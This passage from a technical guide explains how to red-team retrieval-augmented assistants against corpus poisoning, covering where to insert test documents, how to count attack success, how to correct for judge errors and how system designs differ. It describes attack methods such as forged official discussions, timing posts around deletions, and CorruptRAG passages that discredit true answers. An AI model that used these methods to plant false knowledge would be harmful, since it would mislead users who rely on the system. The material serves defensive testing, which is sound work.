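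*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) lists useful measurements for this stage, including whether a poisoned document is among the top k results, its rank, and the difference between its score and that of the best clean document. Near misses matter because a document that ranks just below the cut-off could be retrieved after a small edit or with a slightly different question. OWASP also suggests giving some test documents a false author, date or source to see whether the system gives them more weight.

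To score the test, someone compares each answer with the baseline and decides whether it endorses the false claim, using a rule the team wrote before seeing any answers. Refusals need their own column in the results.

Before deleting the whole copy, the testers should check whether ordinary deletion works and show the owner the result, even though this takes longer. They should first delete the documents at their source, as a wiki editor would, and see whether the passages disappear from the index after the next synchronisation. OWASP says to check retrieval caches too. The testers should then search for every reference number and false value in the register, ask the target questions again, and compare the answers with the baseline. They should run the same search on the live system, since a single hit there would mean that the copy was not isolated. After that, they can delete the copy and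 its backups.

### Inserting passages directly or submitting documents

Many tests skip most of this work by writing passages straight into the index, and some go further and put them directly in the model's prompt.

| Where the test text enters | Admission and conversion | Retrieval | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prompt | Not tested | Not tested | Tested |
| The index | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
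| The real write path | Tested | Tested | Tested |

Writing directly to the index is fast and easy to repeat, so it is a good way to compare two retrievers or two models. It is also a realistic test of an attacker who has stolen a developer's credentials. For any other attacker, it only shows what would happen if the admission controls had already failed, so better document review would not improve the score.

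Direct insertion can miss attacks that exploit how a chatbot collects its material. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) examined an open-source chatbot that answers technical questions from official documentation, GitHub issues and Stack Overflow threads. The auditors found that its database kept discussions that had been deleted at the source. An attacker who knew the collection schedule could post a false discussion shortly before the software collected new material and delete it afterwards, leaving nothing for the forum's moderators to see.

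A second flaw was in how the software combined comments into one text. A commenter could write something that, after conversion, looked like a separate discussion by an official author. The developers have since fixed this. Both flaws arise before a passage reaches the index, so a test that starts at the index would miss them. Inserting passages directly into the index can therefore make a system look safer than it is, though it can also make it look more vulnerable.

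In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when testers skip retrieval. They used seven published attacks to edit product descriptions in an Amazon shopping data set so that the products would be recommended. In one version of the test, the edited product stayed on the list of ten candidates regardless of how the edit affected its ranking. In the other, they indexed the edited description and ran the full search. In both versions, a second model then re-ranked the candidates.

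A test that skips retrieval can overstate or understate an attack's success. In the full search, about a fifth of the edited products, on average, no longer reached the top ten. The worst-affected attack added a fixed block of instructions to the description. Its success rate fell from 43.5% to 14.8% because the extra text made the description less similar to what the shopper had asked for. Another attack's success rate rose from 49.5% to 53.5% because its text repeated the shopper's question.

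The paper also reports that the success rate of attacks using optimised strings of tokens falls to below 2%, a small drop, since it never exceeded 2.5% on the fixed list. All of these results come from testing one small model, Qwen3-8B, on product recommendations, where success means only that the product appears among three suggestions.

### A worked example

Suppose a company tests its staff-policy assistant from an ordinary employee's account. The testers choose 40 target questions and submit one false document for each through the staff wiki. Of these documents, 30 pass the company's checks and enter the index. The retriever returns 24 of those for their target questions, and the assistant endorses the false claim in 12 of those 24 cases.

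| Stage | Documents remaining | Share of the previous stage | Lost at this stage | What the loss credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 40 | | | |
| Admitted | 30 | 30/40 = 0.75 | 10 | Admission controls |
| Retrieved | 24 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 6 | The retriever, and competition from genuine policies |
| Endorsed | 12 | 12/24 = 0.50 | 12 | The model, its instructions and the other passages in the prompt |

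Multiplying the three shares gives the overall success rate, 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 12 out of 40, because each share is calculated only from documents that passed the previous stage.

If the testers had written all 40 passages directly into the index, they would probably have reported about 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. That estimate assumes the ten refused documents would have done as well as the others, which may be wrong because reviewers may have caught the clumsiest ones. If the testers had put the text directly in the prompt, they might have reported 0.50. All three figures could be correct for the same assistant, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows where the testers inserted the text.

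The company can also use the separate shares to decide where to spend its money. The model stops half of the false claims that reach it, while the admission controls stop only a quarter of the poisoned documents. But the supplier may replace the model. If the next version endorsed 80% of the false claims it received, the overall rate would rise to 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.48. If the company kept the present model and tightened its review until only a quarter of poisoned documents got in, the rate would fall to 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.10.

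Testers should check the reason for each of the ten refusals before counting them as successful defenses. Perhaps reviewers rejected six because nobody could confirm the claim, and the other four failed because the software could not read the file. Those four refusals were accidental, and a real attacker would save the files in another format and try again. The testers should do the same before calculating anything.

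### What the tools do

Software can automate parts of this work. Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* documentation describes a tool that creates poisoned versions of a user's documents and later queries the system to check whether the intended result appears. VexRAG, a Python package (version 0.2.1, May 2026), implements PoisonedRAG and a related attack, HijackRAG. The table is based on the tools' own documentation.

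| Step | Promptfoo | VexRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Create the poisoned text | Yes | Yes |
| Put it in the corpus | The user does this | Yes, straight into the index |
| Test admission controls | Only if the user submits the documents through the real write path | No |
| Question the system and judge the answers | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the text afterwards | The documentation gives no step for this | Yes by default, but an interrupted run may leave some behind |

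Testers who use Promptfoo or VexRAG still have to plan the test. Promptfoo can place documents directly in the prompt, but this doesn't test whether the knowledge base would admit or retrieve them. To create the poisoned versions, it sends each document's full contents to a remote service, along with the user's stated goal and account email. It cannot do this step locally, so a company with confidential policies should give it invented documents. VexRAG's developers warn users never to run it on a production or shared index, and to back up the database first. They also describe the package as early-stage software and say any release may break existing configurations.

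Owners should check what a tool's "poisoning" test covers. Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* recommends an automated check in its section on data poisoning, but that check only sends the system questions designed to draw out harmful or biased answers. It adds no documents to the knowledge base, so it doesn't test whether the system resists new ones. The guide also explains how to connect a system so that each answer comes with the retrieved passages, which testers need for the retrieval count.

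Published attacks also become outdated. Hu and colleagues warn that owners who test with them may get a false sense of security, because the attacks weaken when a real system splits documents or users rephrase questions. VexRAG's two attacks both date from 2024, so their failure doesn't show that a knowledge base can resist newer ones.

### Red-teaming through questions alone

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) examined whether red-teaming methods that attack through the user's question work on RAG. The study tried two programs, GCG and AutoDAN, that search for text to add to a harmful question so that the model answers instead of refusing. The attacker had full access to the model and could use the retriever but could not change the corpus, so the study didn't test poisoning. It did test the tools that many red teams would try first.

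For each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the researchers chose 50 harmful questions that the model refused both with and without retrieval, and ran each program five times per question. Most of the prompts that overcame Llama-3-8B's refusals without retrieval failed when the model received retrieved documents, regardless of how many. The difference between results with and without retrieval was smaller for Mistral-7B, the less safe model.

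The researchers then ran the programs with five retrieved documents in the prompt. Success was high while those documents stayed fixed. In a live system, though, the added text is part of the search, so it changed which documents the retriever returned. Success dropped again but was still higher than for the prompts developed without retrieval.

The same study found that retrieval made most of the models less safe, even though these attacks failed. The researchers asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions in plain form, with and without passages from Wikipedia. With retrieval, the share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The attack programs did badly because they were designed for a different kind of system, so a red team shouldn't treat their poor results as evidence of safety. Those models are well behind today's, so the percentages are out of date, but a tool built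 for plain chat still needs testing with retrieval switched on before anyone relies on its results.

The study gives testers another reason to record a clean baseline. The researchers judged about 95% of the retrieved sets of documents to be safe, yet Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe answers when using those sets. The model sometimes put harmless information to harmful use and sometimes added knowledge of its own. An unsafe answer during a poisoning test therefore does not by itself show that a test document caused it.

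### What the report should contain

Trail of Bits gives each finding a severity rating, its impact, an attack scenario and a technical discussion, which is a good model for a report on a corpus. In the staff-policy example, one finding might be that any employee can change the assistant's answers about salary payments by editing a wiki page. The scenario would name the account and the write path, and the evidence would be the counts at each stage and how often the result recurred when the testers repeated the question. OWASP asks for such rates instead of a single pass or fail because models can answer the same question differently.

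OWASP ranks findings by whether an attack crosses a permission boundary, whether it affects one document or a shared source, and whether the system can act on the answer. It also warns against dismissing a rare result when the harm would be serious. Severity is still a judgement. Trail of Bits rated the missing deletion as high and the forged official discussion as low, but an owner whose staff trust anything with an official name on it might reverse those ratings. The testers should explain each rating in their report so that the owner can disagree.

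The report also has to identify exactly what the testers tested:

- the model and its version, the system prompt and any filters
- the encoder, passage length and overlap, value of k and re-ranking model
- the date and size of the corpus, and every known difference between the copy and the live system
- the attacker's access and knowledge, the poison budget, and whether the testers designed their documents with the defences in mind
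- the write paths they used, and those they did not

Changing almost any of these can make the result out of date. Xu and colleagues ask researchers to publish most of them too, along with any defence's effect on ordinary answers and on speed, and a measure of uncertainty. They also caution that success rates cannot be ranked across studies with different targets, budgets and attackers. The invented company's 30% therefore cannot be ranked against the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported, because the attacker in their study had five texts per question and no admission controls to pass.

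The report should also include failed attempts and the stage at which each one stopped, because the next tester will want to know whether a small change would make it succeed. It should include proof that the test documents were removed, including the searches the testers ran and the results. The test documents themselves should go in a separate file that only a few people can open, because they are the only part of the report that an attacker could use unchanged.

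## Attack success rate and what it leaves out

Testers can change an attack success rate (ASR) without changing the system, by counting different questions or using a different rule for what makes an answer a success.

### One set of results, four success rates

Suppose testers plant one false document for each of 100 target questions. They know which questions the assistant answered correctly in an earlier run on the clean corpus, and they can see in the logs which false documents the retriever returned. The results below are invented.

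| Correct before the attack | False document retrieved | Questions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 24 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 15 | 12 |
| No | No | 5 | 1 |

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, calculates the ASR over all questions and over three smaller groups. For the invented test, the four rates would be:

| Questions counted | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
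| All | 37/100 | 37% |
| False document retrieved | 36/75 | 48% |
| Correct before the attack | 24/80 | 30% |
| Both | 24/60 | 40% |

An owner who wants to know how often this attack works should use the 37%. The 48% leaves out retrieval failures, so it comes closer to measuring what the model does with a false document. The 30% leaves out questions the assistant already got wrong. One of those questions, in the last row of the first table, counted as a success even though the assistant never saw the false document.

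The 40% is the most useful figure for comparing two models behind the same retriever. But a weaker model answers fewer questions correctly to begin with, so the two rates may cover different questions. Testers can avoid this by counting only questions that both models answered correctly before the attack.

The choice of rate matters in practice. Korn added plainly written false passages to an ordinary RAG system and asked it 921 questions. The retriever found only about 61.5% of the passages, and the four rates, in the order of the table, were 32.8%, 52.1%, 30.7% and 49.3%. With a version of CorruptRAG, whose passages the retriever found almost every time, all four rates were between 81.9% and 83.0%.

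Testers who ask each question more than once must also choose how to count successes. If an attack has a 30% chance of working each time and testers ask three times, it will work at least once for 66% of questions and at least twice for 22%. The average over all the answers is still 30%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two ways to get harmful answers from a chatbot in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A method with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

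### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

Many studies count an attack as successful if the target answer appears anywhere in the response. Zou and colleagues used this rule, known as string or substring matching, and checked its results by hand. On Natural Questions, it gave an attack success rate of 97% for both PaLM 2 and GPT-4, while human readers found 98% for PaLM 2 and 92% for GPT-4. Those systems had no defence, so their responses were unlikely to discuss the false claim before giving an answer.

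A defended system may mention the attacker's answer while rejecting it. If the retailer's assistant replies that one notice lists 14 days but the official policy is 30, the customer gets the right answer, but string matching still records a successful attack. *InceptionRAG* (2026), an attack study, also uses string matching but adds paraphrases of the target answer to the search. This catches answers that endorse the claim in different words, but it also matches more answers that reject it.

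A stricter rule can instead undercount successful attacks. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tested an assistant for UK building rules. It counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the false value, left out the true one and was not a refusal. In three cases, the test corpus included an invented 2026 amendment. All 18 answers presented the invented value as current, but none counted as a success because they also gave the true value as the old rule. One answer said that the minimum width of an escape stair had been 800 mm and was now 900 mm, so a builder relying on it would have followed the invented rule.

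Testers should therefore count the responses that present the target answer as true. A person or another model has to read the responses to judge this.

### Four answers to each question

Suppose an assistant gives the target answer to 60 of 100 questions under attack, both with and without a defence. The defence may have done nothing, or it may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled 20 others. To tell these cases apart, Dahal and Xiong save four answers to every question in *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), one for each combination of clean or poisoned corpus and defence on or off. The question, target answer, model and generation settings stay the same.

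The table shows how many answers contained the target answer in one test with 100 HotpotQA questions, one poisoned passage per question and a defence called TrustRAG.

| | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned corpus | 60 | 60 |

For the poisoned corpus, they compare the two answers to each question. Prevention, P, is the share of questions where the target answer appears without the defence but not with it. Introduction, J, is the share where it appears only with the defence. The net reduction is

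N = P − J.

TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers and introduced 20, so N was 0. The usual score is only the share of successful attacks that a defence stops, which here would be 20 out of 60, or 33%. *InceptionRAG* also cannot detect target answers that a defence introduces, because it saves computing time by running each defence only on questions where the attack had already succeeded.

The clean-side change, H, is the share of target answers on the clean corpus with the defence, minus the share without it. Here it was 29 − 17 = 12 percentage points. The last measure, Γ, compares how much poisoning raised the share of target answers before and after the defence was added:

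Γ = (60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 43 − 31 = 12.

Rearranging the same terms gives Γ = N + H. Γ is positive when poisoning makes less difference than before, so it can look like protection even when the number of target answers under attack hasn't fallen. In this test, TrustRAG left that number unchanged, and Γ was positive only because there were more target answers on the clean corpus.

In an extreme case, a "defence" could make the assistant give the target answer to every question, poisoned or not. It would have N = −40 and H = 83, so Γ would be 43. Poisoning would make no difference, because every answer would already be wrong.

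Γ can also be higher for the defence that performs worse. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, TrustRAG had a Γ of 27 and a defence called KeywordAgg had 23. Yet KeywordAgg left fewer target answers under attack (42 against 46) and added fewer on the clean corpus (1 against 9). Dahal and Xiong therefore report Γ together with N, H and the number of target answers that remain.

### What the comparison found

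The study used 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with one or five PoisonedRAG passages per question. The retriever returned five passages, and Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers. The study adapted its defences from published methods. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and then has the model resolve conflicts, while KeywordAgg answers from each passage separately and combines the results. A third defence only prompted the model to be careful with unreliable evidence.

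Dahal and Xiong scored the same saved answers twice, once by string matching and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether each answer endorsed the target. The table gives the counts out of 100 on the poisoned corpus. The numbers in brackets are counts of answers GPT-4o-mini labelled uncertain.

| Test | Scoring | No defence | KeywordAgg | Careful prompt | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 1 passage | String | 60 | 60 | 72 | 60 |
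| | Endorsement | 35 (9) | 34 (13) | 61 (10) | 11 (10) |
| HotpotQA, 5 passages | String | 96 | 91 | 94 | 32 |
| | Endorsement | 77 (10) | 58 (17) | 76 (19) | 9 (6) |
| Natural Questions, 1 passage | String | 64 | 42 | 70 | 46 |
| | Endorsement | 42 (11) | 20 (13) | 55 (13) | 7 (11) |
| Natural Questions, 5 passages | String | 92 | 82 | 92 | 14 |
| | Endorsement | 59 (25) | 47 (13) | 65 (29) | 2 (9) |

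In the first test, string matching showed no benefit from TrustRAG, even though the defense cut endorsements of the target answer from 35 to 11. The researchers read all 40 pairs of answers in which the target string had appeared or disappeared. They confirmed that TrustRAG had prevented a false answer in 16 of the 20 pairs where the string disappeared, but that it had introduced one in only 6 of the 20 where the string appeared. In the other 14, the defended answer mentioned the target while questioning or rejecting it.

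The careful prompt made results worse with one poisoned passage, raising endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The paper doesn't establish why. An owner who added such a prompt without testing it could easily believe it was helping.

Some of the answers counted as successes were not caused by poisoning. In the first test without a defence, 60 answers contained the target string, but for 14 of those questions, the answer given without poisoned passages contained it too. The string was new in the other 46 answers, and it disappeared from 45 of them when the researchers removed the poisoned passages and asked again.

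The same method shows whether an attack needs several passages. On HotpotQA, 96 attacks with five passages succeeded when there was no defense, and in each of them at least one poisoned passage was enough by itself. Other poisoned passages were intended to work only alongside genuine evidence. The target string appeared in 27 of 311 such cases, but only 7 of the 27 needed both the poisoned passage and the genuine evidence, while 17 needed only the poisoned passage. TrustRAG stopped 6 of those 7 but raised the total number of cases in which the target string appeared from 27 to 37.

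A much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, was hardly more resistant to PoisonedRAG. On HotpotQA, the target string appeared in 57 of its answers with one poisoned passage and 95 with five. The researchers did not rerun the defences with this model, so the ranking of the defences may not hold for larger or newer models.

The study also tested detectors that make the system refuse when the retrieved passages look suspicious. One of them, the score-gap detector, looks for an unusual gap in the retrieval scores. The researchers set its threshold on clean questions, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. On HotpotQA, it caught 59 of the 60 successful attacks that used one poisoned passage and none of the 96 that used five. On Natural Questions, it caught 32 of 64 with one passage and 1 of 92 with five.

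The likely reason is that a single poisoned passage scores well above the genuine ones, whereas in the second HotpotQA test all five retrieved passages were poisoned, so none stood out. Even with the threshold loosened to a nominal false-positive rate of 20%, none of the six detectors tested caught more than 4 of the 96. The score-gap detector failed in the same way when Mistral-7B wrote the answers, falling from 78 of 80 caught to 0 of 100. Tests of such detectors need to vary the poison budget, because attackers can choose how many passages to plant.

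A recording error in the same study shows how easily a success rate can come out too low. The software initially saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's final answers. When the researchers recovered the full text, the number of HotpotQA answers containing the target rose from 23 to 60 with one passage and from 26 to 91 with five. Testers should save complete answers and read some of them before trusting any count.

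### How far to trust a model as judge

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so testers usually have a model judge them. Dahal and Xiong checked their judge against human labels on 100 answers, deliberately including many difficult ones. The question of endorsement applied to 95. The judge marked 26 of those as uncertain, and its label matched the human label on 64 of the other 69. It was less reliable at judging whether an answer was correct, matching the human label on 50 of 68.

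Uncertain labels need their own column because they are neither successes nor failures. One way to handle them is to calculate the worst case. If all 10 uncertain TrustRAG answers in the first test were endorsements, TrustRAG's total would be 21, still well below the 35 without a defence. With five passages on Natural Questions, the careful prompt could have from 65 to 94 endorsements and the undefended system from 59 to 84, so we cannot tell from the labels which did better.

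A judge can agree with human labels on most answers and still be unreliable in one category. The judge in Korn's study agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 answers, but when it labelled an answer as correct and as pointing out the contradiction, it was right only about 48.5% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined a different task, recognising harmful answers, and found that common judges often did little better than chance on the output of attacked models.

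Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors change a success rate. If α is the true rate, the judge will on average report

measured ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes the judge recognises, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. In one example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. Its verdicts give an ASR of 60% for the first system and 46% for the second, because it makes more false positives on the first and misses more successes on the second.

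Comparing a system with and without a defence carries the same risk, since a defence can change how the answers are written. TrustRAG often produced long explanations, with a median of about 170 words on clean questions. A judge that is accurate on one-line answers may make different mistakes on long explanations.

Testers can correct for known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula that, for attack success, becomes

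α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If a judge gives an attack success rate of 20%, but comparison with human labels finds that it correctly identifies 90% of successful attacks and counts 10% of failed ones as successes, the corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 12.5%. The two error rates are also estimates, so the margin of error has to include their uncertainty. In one of the paper's examples, getting a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-labelled answers, however many answers the judge scores.

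In a poisoning test, people should label some answers from the defended system and some from the undefended one, without knowing which system produced each answer. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using one set of judge error rates for two models can make the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. In a test on exam questions, the corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence.

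### When a defence stops answering

An assistant that refuses every question has an ASR of zero. In Yingyan He's experiment on building rules, some combinations of defences brought the assistant close to refusing every question. One defence removed passages from documents that were not on an official list. Another compared each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence and withheld the answer if it could not confirm the sentence. The table covers 72 poisoned questions and 78 unpoisoned ones, and counts refusals as wrong.

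| Defence | ASR | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions correct | Unpoisoned questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Document list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The combination has the lowest attack success rate, but users would get far more correct answers under attack with no defence. In these runs, the answer check never found that evidence contradicted an answer, only that the evidence could not confirm one. Some attackers want the assistant to refuse, so a defence like this could produce the result they want.

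Vague answers are harder to count than refusals. Dahal and Xiong tried to measure how much TrustRAG worsens answers to clean questions, using 200 from each data set. Their judge could not decide whether the answer was correct for 147 of the HotpotQA questions and 139 of the Natural Questions ones, compared with 80 and 66 without a defence. They conclude that the size of the effect is unresolved. The judge had the correct answers to compare against, so a customer without them might also struggle to tell whether TrustRAG had answered correctly.

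A useful report gives separate shares for answers that endorse the attacker's target, are correct, are wrong in some other way, or do not settle the question. The third group is easy to forget. One question in the study asked about a cattle festival, with Pongal as the target answer, and the system named a different wrong festival, so the attack failed but the answer was still wrong. Testers should give the same breakdown for the clean corpus, because that is what most users will be querying most of the time.

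### How many questions are enough

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of no successes in 100 independent questions is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so 3% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. When there are no successes, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions. It takes about 300 questions without a success to lower the bound to 1%, and with only 40 the bound is about 7%.

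When some attacks succeed, testers can use the Wilson interval. With an observed rate p̂ in n questions, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 8 successes in 100, this gives about 4% to 15%. The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 3% to 13%, but for zero successes it has no width, which wrongly implies certainty. In the staff-policy example, the 12 successes in 40 attempts have a Wilson interval of about 18% to 45%, so a later test with a rate of 25% would not be enough to show an improvement.

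These calculations assume that the questions are independent. In the experiments by Dahal and Xiong, the questions came in groups of ten that shared a set of injected passages. A passage written for one question could also be retrieved for another, and anything unusual about a group's passages could affect several results, so 100 of these questions provide less information than 100 independent ones.

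The loss depends on how similar the results are within a group. For groups of m questions with a correlation ρ between results in the same group, a common approximation of the effective number of questions is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 100 questions give about as much information as 36 independent ones. Zero successes would then leave an upper bound of about 8%, rather than the 3% for 100 independent questions. If all ten results in a group were always the same, the test would have only ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26%.

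To allow for this, the researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly drawing whole groups of questions at random instead of single questions. In the building-rules experiment, Yingyan He treated questions about the same provision as one block, which turned 150 questions into 125 units. Testers of a company corpus should group questions that depend on the same policy or the same planted document. They should also group repeats of the same question, because asking 20 questions five times each produces 100 answers but covers only 20 questions.

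When testers compare a defence with no defence on the same questions, only the answers that change are informative. On HotpotQA with one passage, the careful prompt prevented 7 target answers and introduced 19, by string matching. If the prompt made no difference, each of those 26 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. TrustRAG prevented 20 and introduced 20, so there is no sign of a net effect, but the interval for N runs from −12 to 13 percentage points, and a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

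These intervals apply only to the attacks tested. The score-gap detector caught 59 out of 60, which gives a Wilson interval of roughly 91% to 99.7%, but its catch rate fell to zero when the attacker added four more passages per question.

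## Why some systems resist poisoning better than others

The same poisoned passage can mislead one system and have no effect on another that uses the same language model. Korn tested four system designs, all using GPT-5-mini, on the same 921 questions, with one poisoned passage per question in the corpus. In one round, the passage was a plainly written false claim. In another, it was a CorruptRAG text, which presents the correct answer as outdated.

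### One model in four designs

The simplest design is plain RAG, which gives the model ten retrieved passages. In the agentic design, the model runs the search itself and can reword the question, search again or open a particular document before it answers.

The recursive design gives the model far more to read. Software finds the Wikipedia articles that contain the top 100 passages and supplies every passage from those articles, typically about 2,600. This is usually more than the model can read at once, so it writes code to sort and compare the passages and calls more copies of itself to read selected parts.

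In the remaining design, MADAM-RAG, ten copies of the model debate the answer. Each copy first answers from one retrieved passage. Over several rounds, it reads the others' answers and revises its own. Another copy then writes the final answer.

The table shows the results with the CorruptRAG texts. The success rate covers only the questions each design answered correctly without poison, while the next two columns cover all 921 questions.

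| Design | Correct without poison | Attack success rate | Endorsed a wrong answer | Gave several answers without choosing | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.0% | 81.9% | 72.6% | 10.9% | 6 s |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 43.8% | 29.3% | 18.2% | 11 s |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 24.4% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 80 s |
| Debate | 56.6% | 45.5% | 1.5% | 52.2% | 337 s |

The recursive and agentic systems endorsed a wrong answer equally often, even though the attack's success rate was much lower against the recursive system. The success rate also counts answers that offer both the true and the false answer, and the agentic system gave many more of those. Some of the recursive system's errors were unrelated to the attack, since it was wrong on 6.8% of questions with a clean corpus, compared with 2.3% for the agentic system.

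The recursive system gave more correct answers under attack (69% against 52%), but Korn estimates that it costs about six cents per question, more than 50 times as much as the agentic one. An owner who mainly worries about confident errors would get little for the extra money.

The debate system's figures are hard to interpret because it worked badly even without an attack. On the clean corpus, it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of the questions. The attack had 478 "successes" against it, but only 14 of its answers endorsed a wrong answer, and most of the others listed several possibilities. When asked about the origin of the name Marilyn, seven copies supported the correct answer and one supported the false answer, and the final response presented both as possible. Korn's version used a different model from the original and did far worse than the original's reported results, so these figures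 are weak evidence about debate in general.

Korn also compared the two kinds of poisoned passage on questions where both reached the model. The CorruptRAG wording raised the attack success rate by 32 percentage points for plain RAG and 30 for the agentic design, but only 8 for the recursive one. It made no measurable difference in the debate, perhaps because the copies pass on answers but not the persuasive text behind them. The agentic system's extra searching did not protect it from the persuasive wording. When it gave a wrong answer, it repeated phrases such as "latest data" or "outdated" 63% of the time, compared with 34% for plain RAG.

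The kind of question mattered as well. The attack succeeded against all four designs on 119 questions and against none on 114. The correct answers had a median length of 15 characters in the first group and 56 in the second. A short answer, such as a name or a date, may be easier to replace with something equally plausible. Many facts an attacker would want to change in a company corpus are short, such as prices, deadlines and account numbers.

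### More context or better reasoning

The recursive design may resist poisoning because the false passage is one of about 2,600 instead of one of ten. It may also handle contradictions better, since it compares passages systematically. Korn's experiment cannot separate these explanations because the design changes both the number of passages and how they are compared. Giving plain RAG the same passages would help separate them, but about 90% of the sets exceeded GPT-5-mini's 128,000-token limit.

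Korn argues that the amount of text is not the whole explanation. The plain false passages reached the recursive system for about 94.5% of questions, compared with 61.5% for plain RAG, yet the recursive system resisted them better. But each false passage was one among thousands, so the larger amount of clean text could explain this result too. Korn proposes two better tests. One would use a model that accepts longer inputs, and the other would give plain RAG 10, 50 and then 100 passages to see how the success rate changes.

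The agentic result has the same problem, because every additional search can bring in more clean passages. In some of Korn's examples, the system explicitly followed the majority of its sources. If clean text explains most of the benefit, an owner might get much of that benefit by improving the corpus, without a more elaborate design.

### When correct texts outnumber the poison

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this. Its test suite, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets. The researchers also made two larger versions of each corpus by adding texts that support the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer from five retrieved passages. The table gives the Natural Questions results for the black-box version of PoisonedRAG and the reworded version of CorruptRAG.

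| Corpus | PoisonedRAG: share of retrieved passages | PoisonedRAG: success rate | CorruptRAG: share of retrieved passages | CorruptRAG: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 62% | 95% | 88% |
| Medium expansion | 48% | 11% | 40% | 50% |
| Large expansion | 19% | 3% | 17% | 20% |

The shares are the paper's retrieval scores, assuming the attacker added five texts per question. Some attacks reached perfect scores, which are possible only with that number.

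Additional correct texts take places in the search results that poisoned texts would otherwise fill, and they give the model more evidence against the false claim. The second effect is visible in the medium expansion, where PoisonedRAG's texts still filled almost half the places but the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CorruptRAG, which discredits the correct texts, filled slightly fewer places but succeeded 50% of the time.

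The medium expansion lowered CorruptRAG's success rate more than five of the seven defences did on the original corpus. Retrieving more passages is not a substitute for expanding the corpus. On the original Natural Questions corpus, most searches returned only one correct text, so a higher k mainly added irrelevant ones, and most attacks remained effective. In the medium expansion, a higher k even made CorruptRAG more successful.

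A company corpus often has very little of this protection. The retailer's return period may appear in a single policy, because good document management discourages copies. The system can then retrieve only one correct passage to counter a false notice about laptop returns, or none if the policy ranks too low. Wikipedia, by contrast, may repeat a fact in its articles on a film, its director and its leading actor.

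Copying the policy many times would create a new risk. If the period changed from 30 days to 45 and staff missed several copies, the system could retrieve more copies with the old figure than the new one and give the wrong answer, even without an attacker. The retailer would do better to write short official answers to its highest-risk questions and generate them from the same record as the policy, so that they all change together. These answers increase the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs, but an attacker who can add unlimited documents can still outnumber them, so they work best when the retailer also limits how much one account can add.

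### Attacks built for harder conditions

Researchers have since designed attacks for systems that resisted the earlier ones. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) targets defences that compare the retrieved passages with one another. *ToxicRAG* limits the attacker to one document per question, and *InceptionRAG* uses two poisoned passages among a larger number of clean ones. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets systems that turn their documents into a graph before searching them.

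| Attack | Poisoned texts per question | Passages retrieved | Success rate | PoisonedRAG in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide and Doubt | 5 | 5 | 67% on HotpotQA, 61% on Natural Questions | 53% and 54% |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 5 | 61–91% | 22–46% |
| InceptionRAG | 2 | 10 | 83–90% | 32–76% |
| KEPo | 1 | Graph search | 72% in local search, 32% in global search | 40% and 11% |

These rates cannot be ranked against each other either. The rates for Divide and Doubt, for example, are averages over one undefended system and eight defended ones.

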